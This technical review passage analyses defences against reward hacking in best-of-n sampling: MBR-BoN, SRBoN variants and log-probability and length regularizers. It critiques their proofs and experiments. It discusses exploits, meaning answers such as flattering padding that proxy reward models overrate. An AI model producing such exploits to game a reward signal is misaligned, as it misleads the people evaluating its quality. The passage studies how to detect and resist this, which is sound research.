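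The condition is an odd description of real errors because it rules out a reward model that overrates one answer and scores all the others correctly, since the average of exp(ε/β) would then exceed 1. Subtracting a constant from all the errors makes them meet the condition without changing which answer is better, but it weakens the guarantee by the same constant. For an exploit overrated by 1.6 in a pool of five equally weighted answers, with β = 1, the constant is 0.58. The condition also does not depend on what the answers say, so two nearly identical texts can have very different errors. In experiments, SRBoN-KL performed worse than plain best-of-n in every setting, and Ichihara and colleagues suggest that the real errors may have exceeded the theoretical limits.

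Theorem 3.2 deals with SRBoN-WD and is the one that bears on similarity. It says that SRBoN-WD solves

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R - \varepsilon] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[\varepsilon] \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\varepsilon(y) - \varepsilon(y')| \le \beta\, C(y,y').$$

The condition requires the reward model's error to vary smoothly. If two answers are at distance 0.1, their errors may differ by at most 0.1β. The extra term looks obscure but has a simple meaning. Writing T for the true reward R − ε, the quantity equals

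$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[T] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[T] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[R],$$

and its last part doesn't depend on π or on ε. SRBoN-WD therefore seeks the largest guaranteed improvement over the reference model's average answer, assuming smooth errors.

### Whether exploits are smooth

On any pool without duplicate embeddings, a large enough β satisfies the smoothness condition, but for a given error the required β grows as the distance between answers shrinks. If an exploit is overrated by 1.6 and an ordinary answer at distance 0.7 is scored correctly, β must be at least 1.6/0.7, or about 2.3. With the same error, β must be at least 6.4 at distance 0.25 and at least 80 at distance 0.02. At β = 80, the proxy reward would have almost no effect on which answer is chosen.

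Exploits can easily be this close to ordinary answers, as with the flattering padding discussed earlier. The true quality can also jump while the score stays the same. Two solutions to an arithmetic problem that differ in one digit may have almost identical embeddings, though only one is right. If the reward model overlooks the digit, its error changes abruptly from one solution to the other. The theorem suits errors that grow gradually as answers become stranger, which are also the errors that a preference for typical answers could plausibly catch.

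The condition also requires that any two errors in the pool differ by at most 2β, so if errors have no upper limit, a large enough pool will violate it at any fixed β.

Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that they did not analyse whether real reward errors satisfy the conditions of either theorem. They also note that guarding against the worst case makes the choice too conservative when the proxy reward is accurate.

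### A gap in the proof

A separate problem with the proof of Theorem 3.2 is that one step requires the triangle inequality, which the proof doesn't state and cosine distance violates. The inequality says that the distance between two texts is never greater than the total distance through a third. The proof uses a standard result in linear programming to turn the search for the optimal transport plan into a maximization over two functions, f and g, with f(y) + g(y′) ≤ C(y, y′) for every pair of answers. Ichihara and colleagues then replace g with −f, which leaves one function, the error pattern in the theorem, that must satisfy |f(y) − f(y′)| ≤ C(y, y′). This replacement is valid if f already satisfies that constraint, but the triangle inequality is needed to show that the best f can always be chosen to satisfy it.

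The two sides of the supposed equation differ for three embeddings that lie in a plane at angles of 0, 45 and 90 degrees. The cosine distance is 1 − cos 45°, or 0.293, between neighbours and 1 between the outer pair. If all the probability moves from the first text to the third, the Wasserstein distance is 1, because the only plan moves it directly. But a function that changes by at most 0.293 between neighbours can change by at most 0.586 from end to end, so the single-function formula gives 0.586.

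The violation gets worse with more intermediate texts, because cosine distance grows roughly with the square of a small angle. Two texts 10 degrees apart are at distance 0.015, but ten steps of 1 degree add up to only 0.0015. In a very dense pool, the smoothness condition would force the error to be almost constant along such a chain, so the theorem would protect against hardly any errors. The problem may not arise in small pools. For instance, if all the distances lie between 0.2 and 0.4, no detour can be shorter than the direct route.

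One way to repair the theorem is to keep the smoothness condition and measure distance along the shortest route through the pool, which does satisfy the triangle inequality. The theorem then holds for a penalty that is sometimes smaller than the one SRBoN-WD uses. The other way is to replace cosine distance with its square root, which is proportional to the straight-line distance between unit embeddings. In the example, the detour then has length 1.08, compared with 1 for the direct route. But this changes the selection rule, and the dot-product shortcut no longer works.

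### A guarantee for MBR-BoN itself

Ichihara and colleagues say that their guarantees don't apply directly to the deterministic rules, whose analysis they leave to future work. This limitation matters because the stochastic rule SRBoN-WD behaves differently from the deterministic MBR-BoN. When π_ref is the pool's empirical distribution, SRBoN-WD has a simple solution. Each answer in the pool has probability 1/n, and the optimal plan moves that probability to wherever reward minus transport cost is highest. The rule therefore draws a random answer y′ from the pool and returns the y that maximizes R(x, y) − βC(y, y′). It replaces y′ only with an answer whose extra reward exceeds β times its distance from y′. As β goes to infinity, SRBoN-WD becomes random sampling, whereas MBR-BoN becomes MBR decoding.

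A weaker result does hold for MBR-BoN, and it needs neither randomization nor the triangle inequality. Suppose that the errors are smooth. The error of an answer y can then exceed the pool's average error by at most β times y's average distance from the pool. With bars for averages over the pool, it follows that

$$T(y) - \bar{T} \;\ge\; R(x,y) - \frac{\beta}{n}\sum_{y' \in Y} C(y,y') - \bar{R}.$$

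The right-hand side is the MBR-BoN score of y minus a constant. So MBR-BoN returns the answer with the highest lower bound on its improvement over a random draw from the pool. This is the best justification for the formula in the robust-optimization account.

The bound can be very loose. Suppose the four ordinary answers in the pool of five have correct proxy rewards of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and the exploit scores 1.6 but is worth 0. The distances given earlier satisfy the triangle inequality, and β = 2.5 is large enough for the errors to count as smooth.

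| Rule | Average true quality | Guaranteed gain over a random draw | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 0.56 | 0 | 0 |
| Best-of-n | 0 | −0.68 | −0.56 |
| SRBoN-WD | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| MBR-BoN | 1.00 | −0.53 | 0.44 |

MBR-BoN finds the best answer, but the theory guarantees only that its choice is at most 0.53 worse than a random draw. SRBoN-WD can always fall back on the random draw, so its guaranteed improvement over that draw is never negative. The drawback is that it returns the exploit whenever the random draw is the exploit, which happens a fifth of the time.

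With three such exploits and the two best ordinary answers in the pool, the order of the two methods reverses, and MBR-BoN always returns an exploit while SRBoN-WD still returns an ordinary answer in 40% of runs. The exploit is 0.36 worse than the pool's average, which is within the loss of up to 0.62 that the guarantee allows. MBR-BoN therefore needs exploits to be rare in the pool, even when errors are smooth.

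## Measurements: similarity against model probability

Mean similarity is one measure of how typical an answer is. Another is the probability the reference model assigns to it, so a rule could penalize improbable answers instead of dissimilar ones. Jinnai and colleagues compared the two measures on real pools of answers and found that mean similarity tracks distance from the centre of the pool, while log probability hardly does. The first finding is nearly guaranteed mathematically, but the second is an empirical result consistent with the log-probability penalty's poor performance in experiments.

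### Distance from the centre

Jinnai and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from each of four datasets: AlpacaFarm, the two halves of hh-rlhf (Anthropic's collection of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness), and a set of German sentences to translate into English. They sampled 128 answers to each prompt and embedded them. They then ran principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the embeddings vary most, and kept each answer's coordinates along the top 2, 5 or 10 directions. They measured an answer's distance from the centre as the sum of the absolute values of its coordinates. The table gives the average correlations with this distance.

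| Correlated with distance | 2 components | 5 components | 10 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean similarity, AlpacaFarm | −0.57 | −0.75 | −0.85 |
| Mean similarity, helpfulness | −0.57 | −0.75 | −0.84 |
| Mean similarity, harmlessness | −0.61 | −0.75 | −0.86 |
| Mean similarity, translation | −0.39 | −0.57 | −0.67 |
| Log probability, AlpacaFarm | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Most of this follows from the algebra of cosine similarity. Mean similarity is the dot product of an answer's unit embedding e_i with the pool's average ē, and the squared distance between those two vectors is

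$$\|e_i-\bar e\|^2 \;=\; 1+\|\bar e\|^2-2\,e_i\cdot\bar e.$$

The first two terms are the same for every answer in a pool, so mean similarity equals a constant minus half the squared distance. The correlation between the two is therefore exactly −1 in any pool. In the earlier pool of four ordinary answers and one exploit, mean similarities of 0.74 and 0.44 correspond to squared distances of 0.20 and 0.80.

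The measured correlations are weaker only because the test approximates the distance, keeping only a few directions and adding up absolute values instead of squares. Keeping more directions improves the approximation, so the correlations are stronger with 10 components than with 2. Jinnai and colleagues also tried independent component analysis, a related method that usually rescales all its components to the same variance. With 10 of these components, the correlations on hh-rlhf were only about −0.68 and −0.69, probably because minor directions counted as much as major ones.

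In the translation test, Jinnai and colleagues instead measured similarity with a version of COMET, which isn't symmetric between the two translations and also compares them with the source sentence. The identity doesn't hold for such a measure, so the −0.67 is an empirical finding. It suggests that central translations tend to score well on COMET similarity too.

None of these correlations involves a reward model. A pool made up entirely of exploits could produce the same figures, since they don't measure answer quality. To test the defence, one would have to check whether the answers that the reward model overrates have lower mean similarity to the pool than the others. One could do this by computing, within each pool, the correlation between mean similarity and the amount by which the proxy reward exceeds the gold reward, after putting both rewards on a common scale.

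### Probability and distance

The algebra doesn't determine the correlation with log probability, which was about 0.08, close to zero. The sign is the opposite of what a measure of typicality should give, since answers further out were very slightly more probable. The correlation also varied a lot between prompts, with a standard deviation of about 0.23. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.09 with 128 answers, so the more probable answers really were more central on some prompts and less central on others.

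This comparison uses the approximate distance rather than mean similarity itself, so it only loosely constrains the correlation between mean similarity and log probability. If, for a single prompt, the 10-component distance has a correlation of −0.85 with mean similarity and 0.08 with log probability, the correlation between those two could be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.46. A strong link seems unlikely because the result hardly changes with the number of components, but measuring the correlation directly would settle the question.

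### From a KL penalty to a log probability

Jinnai and colleagues derived the log-probability penalty from the standard recipe for fine-tuning, which maximizes reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. For a rule π_y that always returns the text y, every term of the divergence except one is zero:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_y\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_{y'}\pi_y(y')\log\frac{\pi_y(y')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}=-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

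The selection rule therefore becomes

$$\arg\max_{y\in Y}\;\left[R(x,y)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\right].$$

As β grows, this approaches picking the most probable answer in the pool.

In fine-tuning, the KL divergence is the average improbability (negative log-probability) of the outputs under the reference model minus their entropy, which measures their variety. The two terms cancel when outputs are sampled from the unmodified reference model. The derivation applies the divergence to a single text, which has zero entropy, so only the penalty for improbability remains.

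The penalty also depends on wording, as with "I will" and "I'll" in the earlier example. Suppose the model gives two answers the same total probability, but the first has 100 equally likely wordings and the second has only one. Each wording of the first answer is then 100 times less probable than the second answer, a disadvantage of log 100, or 4.6 nats. If an exploit is a stock phrase, the penalty would favour it over a sound answer that the model can phrase in many ways.

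A range of β that suits one regularizer can be useless for the other because their values differ so much in size. For the earlier question about Broadway actors, the penalties had a mean of 1,854 nats and a standard deviation of 1,039. Like the maximum, this mean looks too high. It would require over 7 nats per token at the cap of 256 tokens, or an average probability of about 1 in 1,400, so the sums may include something besides the sampled answer. If the figures are correct, a difference of one standard deviation changes an answer's total by 0.10 at β = 0.0001 and by 10 at β = 0.01. Mean similarity differs by at most 2 between answers, so at β = 0.0001 it changes the total by at most 0.0002.

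### Short answers are probable answers

A text's log probability is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. Each of these is zero or negative, so adding a token never raises the total. If the average is −1 nat per token, a 60-token answer has a log probability of −60 nats and a 200-token answer has −200, even if both are ordinary replies.

Ichihara and colleagues found that the correlation between an answer's length and its probability was −0.88 on AlpacaFarm, −0.92 on the harmlessness prompts and −0.85 on the helpfulness prompts. The log-probability penalty is therefore mostly a preference for short answers. This makes its near-zero correlation with distance from the centre less surprising, because a short answer and a long one on the same subject can have similar embeddings.

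The correlation between an answer's probability and its gold reward was −0.22 on AlpacaFarm, −0.10 on helpfulness and 0.09 on harmlessness, where a brief refusal can be a good answer. These results give little support for a preference for brevity, even though best-of-n with a flawed reward model often selects padded answers. However, the gold reward might overrate long answers, in which case the correlations understate the merits of brevity. Ichihara and colleagues took the opposite view of brevity and tested a regularizer that penalizes short answers.

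### How the penalty performed

In the first version of their paper, Jinnai and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each of AlpacaFarm's 805 evaluation instructions, chose among them with one public reward model and judged the chosen answers with another. When the two models agreed only loosely, the log-probability penalty beat best-of-n at a well-chosen β, but its performance was sensitive to that choice. They apparently picked the best β using the same results they reported, which overstates the performance of any method with an adjustable weight. In the final version, they moved the penalty to an appendix and called its improvement over best-of-n "marginal".

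In a stricter test, Ichihara and colleagues tuned β on separate prompts, trying values from 0.0001 to 20, and then measured win rates against best-of-n. They used five public reward models as proxies and a sixth, Eurus-RM-7B, as the gold reward. The table shows the penalty's win rates in per cent, with those of a randomly drawn answer in parentheses.

| Proxy reward model | AlpacaFarm | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
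|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 47.7 (20.5) | 48.2 (26.7) | 44.9 (23.6) |
| SHP-Large | 26.4 (30.3) | 46.9 (52.7) | 19.9 (23.7) |
| SHP-XL | 26.2 (29.4) | 40.4 (46.3) | 13.9 (15.1) |
| PairRM | 50.0 (27.1) | 50.0 (28.0) | 50.0 (23.3) |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 48.6 (3.0) | 47.4 (7.1) | 50.0 (0.8) |

The penalty's win rate never exceeded 50%. With the two SHP models, it did worse than a random draw on all three datasets, so it was selecting poor answers, not just cancelling the reward model's information. Its worst win rate was 13.9%, with SHP-XL on the helpfulness dataset, compared with 33.2% for MBR decoding, which ignores the reward model.

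These figures partly reflect the choice of β. The tuned value was 0.0001 in all 15 settings, the smallest Ichihara and colleagues tried, which suggests even this was too large. MBR-BoN also needed far smaller weights with the SHP models than with OASST, so the SHP models seem to give scores in a narrow range. A log-probability term that barely changes OASST's ranking can therefore override the SHP models' rankings. The win rates of exactly 50.0 with PairRM probably mean that the penalty changed few or no choices. With β at 0 the rule is best-of-n and scores 50% by definition, so smaller values would have raised the low figures towards 50%. The experiment can't rule out a small gain with β below 0.0001, but it gives no sign of one.

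### Tempering, where probability does help

A more favourable result for model probability comes from Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*. Their method aims at the distribution

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\alpha}\,\exp\!\left(\gamma R(x,y)\right),$$

where γ is the weight on the reward. The exponent α "tempers" the reference model. Values above 1 concentrate it on its most probable answers, 0 makes it uniform, and negative values favour the answers it considers improbable.

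To approximate this distribution, the method samples a pool from the reference model and picks an answer with probability proportional to exp((α − 1) log π_ref + γR). The coefficient of log π_ref is α − 1 because sampling from the model already counts its probability once. Wang and colleagues note that this term is analogous to the log-probability penalty. Always picking the answer with the largest exponent gives exactly the rule of Jinnai and colleagues, with β = (α − 1)/γ when γ is positive. A positive β therefore means an α above 1, so probability counts once when the pool is sampled and again when the rule selects from it. The usual KL-regularized optimum has α = 1, so it needs no log-probability term.

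Wang and colleagues first tested tempering on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with pictures. They paired the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5-7B with an artificial reward model whose accuracy they could set, and chose α and γ on 200 questions with known answers. When the reward model was accurate, the best α was close to 0, which nearly removes the reference model's influence. When the reward model was moderately accurate, the best α was larger. Without a reward model, always choosing the most probable option gave the right answer 66.1% of the time, compared with 63.4% for sampling, so the model's probabilities carried information about correctness.

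Neither defect of the penalty affects this task, because each answer is a single letter. All answers have the same length, and the model can't split an option's probability among paraphrases, so the probability of "B" is the model's confidence in B.

Their second test used full written solutions to GSM8K school mathematics problems. One of four small language models wrote up to 200 solutions to each problem, and all four then scored them by log probability, with no separate reward model. Wang and colleagues divided each log probability by the number of tokens to avoid length bias. They then combined the four scores using a weighted combination, the "sharpened logarithmic opinion pool" (SLOP) of the title. They fitted the weights on 200 problems and tested on the other 1,119.

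| Model that writes the solutions | Accuracy of a random solution | Best unweighted best-of-n | Highest SLOP score | Weight on the writer's own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 62.8% | −0.04 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.0% | −2.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% | 17.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% | 8.8 |

Gemma's and Qwen2's own probabilities contributed little to their large gains. In both cases the fitted weight on Phi-3.5, by far the most accurate of the four models, was about 34 or 35, so a stronger model was in effect acting as the reward model. The weights on Gemma's and Qwen2's own scores were slightly or clearly negative, and the method subtracts another 1 from them at selection, which is the opposite of what the log-probability penalty does. The two better models had strongly positive weights on their own scores, which matches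 the penalty. Individual weights are hard to interpret because the four scores overlap, so a fit can trade one off against another, but the difference in sign fits the idea that a model's probability is worth following only if the model is good at the task.

The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Ichihara and colleagues applied whole-text probability to open-ended requests, where it mostly measured length, and gave it only positive weights. Wang and colleagues removed the effect of length, used tasks with one correct answer and chose the sign of the weight using calibration data. They didn't test a similarity term or open-ended instructions, so their results don't show whether probability per token would be a better regularizer than mean similarity on prompts like AlpacaFarm's.

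## Experiments comparing MBR-BoN with plain best-of-n

Two papers with overlapping authors compare MBR-BoN with plain best-of-n on nearly the same prompts and models. Jinnai and colleagues report that MBR-BoN outperforms best-of-n in almost every setting. In the follow-up by Ichihara and colleagues, the two methods roughly tie in most settings, and MBR-BoN does clearly better in two. In both papers, the gains are largest where the proxy reward is poor. A defence against reward hacking would be expected to show this pattern, but the pattern has other possible explanations.

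### Prompts, models and judges

Both papers use the 805 evaluation instructions from AlpacaFarm and 1,000 test prompts from each half of hh-rlhf, and choose β using 1,000 training prompts per dataset. The reference model is Mistral-7B-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to follow instructions. Jinnai and colleagues also use the 3-billion-parameter Dolly. All the selection rules choose from the same pool of up to 128 answers, so no method benefits from having better samples.

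The main proxies are three public reward models. OASST comes from the OpenAssistant project, and SHP-Large and SHP-XL are two sizes of one design. The gold reward comes from Eurus-RM-7B, which did well on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. On AlpacaFarm, Jinnai and colleagues found an average rank correlation with Eurus of 0.32 for SHP-Large, 0.39 for SHP-XL and 0.40 for OASST. If the scores are roughly normal, a correlation of 0.40 means that the proxy and Eurus rank two random answers in the same order about 64% of the time.

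Neither paper used human judges or labelled which answers were exploits. An answer counts as better if Eurus scores it higher. If both the proxy and Eurus give an exploit an undeservedly high score, it counts as a good answer, and a selection rule that avoids it gets a lower score.

### Gains that shrink as the proxy improves

In the early draft of their paper, Jinnai and colleagues report higher gold rewards from Eurus for MBR-BoN than for best-of-n with all three proxies, for both reference models on AlpacaFarm and for Mistral on hh-rlhf. In the published version, they add that MBR-BoN also beats MBR decoding. MBR-BoN had lower proxy rewards than best-of-n, and in the draft they interpret this, together with the higher gold rewards, as a sign that the method mitigates reward hacking. But the lower proxy rewards are automatic, since best-of-n always picks the answer with the highest proxy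 reward. The higher gold rewards show that mean similarity provides useful information, but that information could be about exploits or just about quality in general.

They also used other reward models as the gold standard in place of Eurus. MBR-BoN could still beat best-of-n, so the gains are not specific to Eurus. The exception was when the proxy and gold models were very similar. For example, SHP-Large and SHP-XL have a correlation of 0.66, and the similarity term gave little or no advantage when one was the proxy for the other. However, these comparisons plot results for many values of β on the test prompts, so they don't show that a user would have found a good β.

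In the most direct test of the mechanism, Jinnai and colleagues trained their own reward models. They trained a gold model, based on the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia language model, on all 9,600 comparisons in AlpacaFarm's training set, and proxies based on the 1-billion-parameter Pythia on the first 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 of those comparisons. The proxies' average rank correlations with the gold model were 0.19, 0.33 and 0.36 respectively.

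Here plain best-of-n led to reward hacking, as gold reward rose up to a certain pool size and then fell. MBR-BoN's advantage over best-of-n was largest for large pools and poorly aligned proxies. With the proxy trained on 4,000 comparisons, the two methods performed about equally.

This pattern fits the theory well, since the similarity term helps most where best-of-n is most over-optimized. But the advantage is a win rate against best-of-n at the same n, so it can rise even while MBR-BoN's own answers get slightly worse, if best-of-n's answers get worse by more. The results therefore don't show that MBR-BoN keeps improving as the pool grows. The proxies differ from the gold model mainly in size and amount of training data. A proxy trained on judgments from the same annotators as the gold model shares the biases it picked up from them, so the evaluation misses any exploit of those biases.

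Even the best Pythia proxy had a correlation of only 0.36, slightly below the 0.40 between OASST and Eurus. If a correlation of this size is enough to remove MBR-BoN's advantage, the gains with OASST and SHP-XL on AlpacaFarm should be small.

### Fifteen win rates

Ichihara and colleagues found this. They added two proxies, PairRM and RM-Mistral-7B, and chose β on the training prompts before testing. They also tested a length regularizer, which takes an answer's proxy reward and subtracts β divided by the answer's length in tokens. The table gives each method's percentage win rate against best-of-n, with pools of 128 answers from Mistral. SRBoN-WD and SRBoN-KL are the stochastic rules from the theory section.

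| Prompts | Proxy | Correlation with gold | MBR-BoN | MBR decoding | Random answer | Length regularizer | SRBoN-WD | SRBoN-KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | OASST | 0.39 | 50.6 | 36.0 | 20.5 | 52.0 | 50.1 | 12.6 |
| AlpacaFarm | SHP-Large | 0.29 | 50.2 | 42.8 | 30.3 | 50.3 | 50.6 | 20.9 |
| AlpacaFarm | SHP-XL | 0.35 | 49.0 | 40.8 | 29.4 | 50.2 | 49.5 | 18.7 |
| AlpacaFarm | PairRM | 0.33 | 50.7 | 39.1 | 27.1 | 50.1 | 50.0 | 28.0 |
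| AlpacaFarm | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.62 | 49.9 | 13.0 | 3.0 | 50.8 | 50.1 | 4.7 |
| Harmlessness | OASST | 0.37 | 52.1 | 40.8 | 26.7 | 52.2 | 49.7 | 20.5 |
| Harmlessness | SHP-Large | 0.09 | 62.2 | 57.4 | 52.7 | 54.8 | 51.2 | 42.3 |
| Harmlessness | SHP-XL | 0.14 | 57.1 | 50.7 | 46.3 | 54.2 | 49.8 | 37.1 |
| Harmlessness | PairRM | 0.36 | 50.0 | 42.7 | 28.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 30.4 |
| Harmlessness | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.60 | 49.9 | 14.8 | 7.1 | 51.6 | 49.9 | 5.5 |
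| Helpfulness | OASST | 0.39 | 52.5 | 41.4 | 23.6 | 52.7 | 50.4 | 13.4 |
| Helpfulness | SHP-Large | 0.38 | 52.4 | 39.2 | 23.7 | 49.9 | 49.5 | 18.5 |
| Helpfulness | SHP-XL | 0.50 | 50.1 | 33.2 | 15.1 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 11.8 |
| Helpfulness | PairRM | 0.34 | 50.1 | 40.0 | 23.3 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 24.3 |
| Helpfulness | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.75 | 49.9 | 6.1 | 0.8 | 50.2 | 50.0 | 1.4 |

Apart from the two SHP proxies on the harmlessness prompts, MBR-BoN's win rates lie between 49.0% and 52.5% and average 50.6%. Many of these differences could be due to chance. If the two methods gave different answers on every prompt, the standard error of a win rate would be 1.8 points for 805 prompts and 1.6 points for 1,000. Ties reduce this error, so if the methods gave the same answer on three quarters of the prompts, it would halve, and a win rate of 52.5% would be convincing. The published table doesn't include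 error bars or the number of ties.

With RM-Mistral-7B, by far the best proxy, MBR-BoN scored 49.9 on all three datasets. With a tuned β, the similarity term didn't help but did almost no harm. MBR decoding, which doesn't use the proxy, won on only 6.1% to 14.8% of prompts.

The AlpacaFarm results seem to conflict with those of Jinnai and colleagues, who reported gains with OASST and both SHP models. The two papers used the same reference model, prompts and gold model, and arrived at the same β for each of these proxies. The results may differ because the papers measured success differently. The early draft reports Eurus scores, while a win rate doesn't reflect the size of each win. Suppose MBR-BoN avoids a disastrous answer on 2% of prompts and otherwise makes the same choices as best-of-n. Its win rate is only 51%, but its average score could be much higher than best-of-n's. Rare, severe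 exploits would produce this pattern, but so would a few ordinary answers to which Eurus gives extreme scores.

Ichihara and colleagues repeated the comparison with two stronger reference models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and with three weaker reward models as proxies. They say the Qwen results were the same overall as the Mistral results, with MBR-BoN ahead of the baselines. For these runs, as for those with alternative gold models, they report win rates on the test prompts across a range of β rather than at a value fixed in advance.

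### The large gains on harmlessness prompts

MBR-BoN's two clear wins, 62.2% with SHP-Large and 57.1% with SHP-XL, are far too large to be due to chance. They are not quite independent evidence, because the two proxies share a training procedure and the prompts are the same. The apparent pattern of larger gains with worse proxies depends mostly on these two results. Among the proxies with correlations between 0.29 and 0.39, the gains range from −1.0 to 2.5 points in no clear order.

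In the case where MBR-BoN scored 62.2%, the proxy, SHP-Large, was close to useless. Its correlation of 0.09 with Eurus means that the two models rank about 53% of pairs the same way, and a random answer from the pool beat best-of-n's choice on 52.7% of prompts. MBR decoding, which picks the most typical answer without using SHP-Large, scored 57.4%. It therefore achieved 7.4 of the 12.2 points that MBR-BoN gained over 50%.

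MBR-BoN beat MBR decoding by 4.8 points, so ignoring the reward model can't fully explain the gain over best-of-n. With SHP-XL, the difference was 6.4 points, which was nearly all of the gain because MBR decoding was only about as good as best-of-n. Both reward models evidently contained some useful information that plain best-of-n did not use.

A rough calculation suggests that best-of-n went wrong mainly with the two SHP models on harmlessness. If proxy and gold scores followed a joint normal distribution in each pool, their correlation would determine how often a random answer beats the one best-of-n picks from 128. A correlation of 0.39, which OASST has on AlpacaFarm and helpfulness, gives about 22%, close to the actual figures of 20.5% and 23.6%. On harmlessness, the calculation predicts 43% for SHP-Large and 39% for SHP-XL, but random answers won 52.7% and 46.3% of the time, so best-of-n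 fell short of the prediction by about 10 and 7 points. It fell short by no more than about 5 points in any of the other 13 settings.

The highest-ranked answers on SHP were thus worse than the rankings as a whole would suggest. Exploits would cause such shortfalls, which are similar in size to MBR-BoN's gains of 12.2 and 7.1 points. A reward model that had learned only what makes an answer helpful could also cause them, by giving its highest scores to the answers that comply most fully with harmful requests. If most answers in the pool were refusals or hedged, the fully compliant ones would also be unusual, and the similarity term could prevent their selection.

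But the same shortfall could arise without exploits if SHP-Large gives many good answers almost identical top scores. Best-of-n would then choose among them more or less arbitrarily, and the similarity term would break the ties. The results for SRBoN-WD are slight evidence of this. Its tuned β with SHP-Large on these prompts was just 0.0001, so by its formula it could give up at most 0.0002 of proxy reward, yet its win rate was 51.2%, not 50%. SRBoN-WD must therefore have chosen differently from best-of-n on at least 24 of the 1,000 prompts, and on those prompts at least two answers must have had nearly equal top scores.

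Mean similarity also seems to indicate quality by itself. MBR decoding had a higher win rate than a random answer in all 15 settings, including those where best-of-n worked well. Adding mean similarity to a weak proxy could therefore help even if the pool contained no exploits, just as averaging two noisy measurements helps. Reading a sample of prompts where MBR-BoN and best-of-n disagreed would show how much each explanation contributes.

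These results also support choosing a better reward model. On the harmlessness prompts, best-of-n beat a random answer 47.3% of the time with SHP-Large and 92.9% of the time with RM-Mistral-7B. The gains from the similarity term were all much smaller than that difference, although part of the difference may come from errors that Eurus and RM-Mistral-7B share.

### A rule that only counts tokens

The length regularizer did about as well as MBR-BoN. Its win rate was higher in nine of the 15 settings, lower in five and equal in one. MBR-BoN had a slightly higher average over all 15 (51.8% against 51.3%), but without the two SHP results on harmlessness, the length regularizer's average was higher (50.8% against 50.6%).

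The rule is

$$\arg\max_{y \in Y}\left[R(x,y)-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\right],$$

where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. It penalizes short answers, but the penalty fades quickly as answers get longer. At β = 20, an answer of 40 tokens has an advantage of 0.5 over one of 20 tokens, while an answer of 250 tokens has an advantage of only 0.02 over one of 200. The regularizer is thus mostly a penalty on very short answers.

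Ichihara and colleagues proposed it because the reference model assigns higher probability to shorter texts. They define a distribution over the pool that gives each answer a probability proportional to 1/|y|, then reward answers for being far from it. The total variation distance between "always return y" and this distribution is

$$1-\frac{1}{Z\,|y|}, \qquad Z=\sum_{y'\in Y}\frac{1}{|y'|},$$

so adding a multiple of the distance to the reward gives the formula above, with Z absorbed into β. This last step is exact for a single prompt only. Z is 1.28 for a pool of 128 answers with 100 tokens each and 2.56 if they have 50 tokens each, so a fixed β in the final rule corresponds to different weights on the distance for different prompts.

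The length regularizer's derivation reverses the usual argument for regularization. It pushes the choice away from a distribution meant to imitate the model's preference for short texts, whereas MBR-BoN pulls the choice towards what the reference model typically writes. Since both do about equally well, these win rates are weak evidence that closeness to the reference model is what helps.

They also raise the question of whether Eurus favours longer answers. Over whole pools, its scores correlate only weakly with length, with averages of 0.11 on AlpacaFarm, 0.08 on harmlessness and 0.07 on helpfulness. Among the five answers that OASST scores highest, however, the average correlation rises to 0.27, 0.24 and 0.28 on the same three datasets. OASST is also the proxy with which the length regularizer consistently gained about 2 points. With SHP-Large on AlpacaFarm and helpfulness, the correlation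 among the top five is −0.04, and the regularizer gained nothing.

This doesn't show whether Eurus's scores are accurate. OASST may overrate some curt answers that Eurus correctly scores lower. Or Eurus may overrate long answers, in which case the regularizer exploits the gold model's bias while appearing to correct the proxy's. Human judgements could show which explanation is correct, as could a comparison restricted to answers of similar length.

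The same doubt applies to MBR-BoN if unusually short answers have low mean similarity, which is plausible because a one-line reply has less in common with a pool of full paragraphs. Some of the similarity term's gains might then be length effects, which a length regularizer could target without an extra embedding model. Length can't easily explain the whole gain on harmlessness with SHP-Large, where the length regularizer scored 54.8% and MBR-BoN 62.2%. In most other settings, the data don't separate the two.

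### The stochastic variants

SRBoN-WD, the randomized rule with the theoretical guarantee, stayed close to best-of-n in all 15 settings, with win rates from 49.5% to 51.2%. In five of them, the tuned β was 0.0001, the smallest value available. SRBoN-WD gained almost nothing in the two settings where MBR-BoN gained most. This makes sense because a large β makes SRBoN-WD return random answers but makes MBR-BoN return typical ones, so MBR-BoN can benefit much more from typical answers being better than average.

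SRBoN-KL did much worse, losing to a random answer in 10 of the 15 settings. These scores are hard to reconcile with its formula, which weights each answer by π_ref times exp(R/β). At β = 0.0001, even a small lead in R + β log π_ref makes an answer overwhelmingly likely, so SRBoN-KL should almost always choose the same answer as the log-probability penalty at that β. The penalty scored 47.7% with OASST on AlpacaFarm, against 12.6% for SRBoN-KL, and also did better in every other setting. Tuning should have found 0.0001, since it was among the candidate values, but the selected β was usually 20.

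Numerical overflow might be responsible. With a reward of 1 and β = 0.0001, the exponential is e^10,000, but standard double-precision arithmetic can only represent numbers up to about e^709. Whatever the cause, the SRBoN-KL results may be weak evidence about the merits of the rule or the theory behind it.

### Training a model on the selected answers

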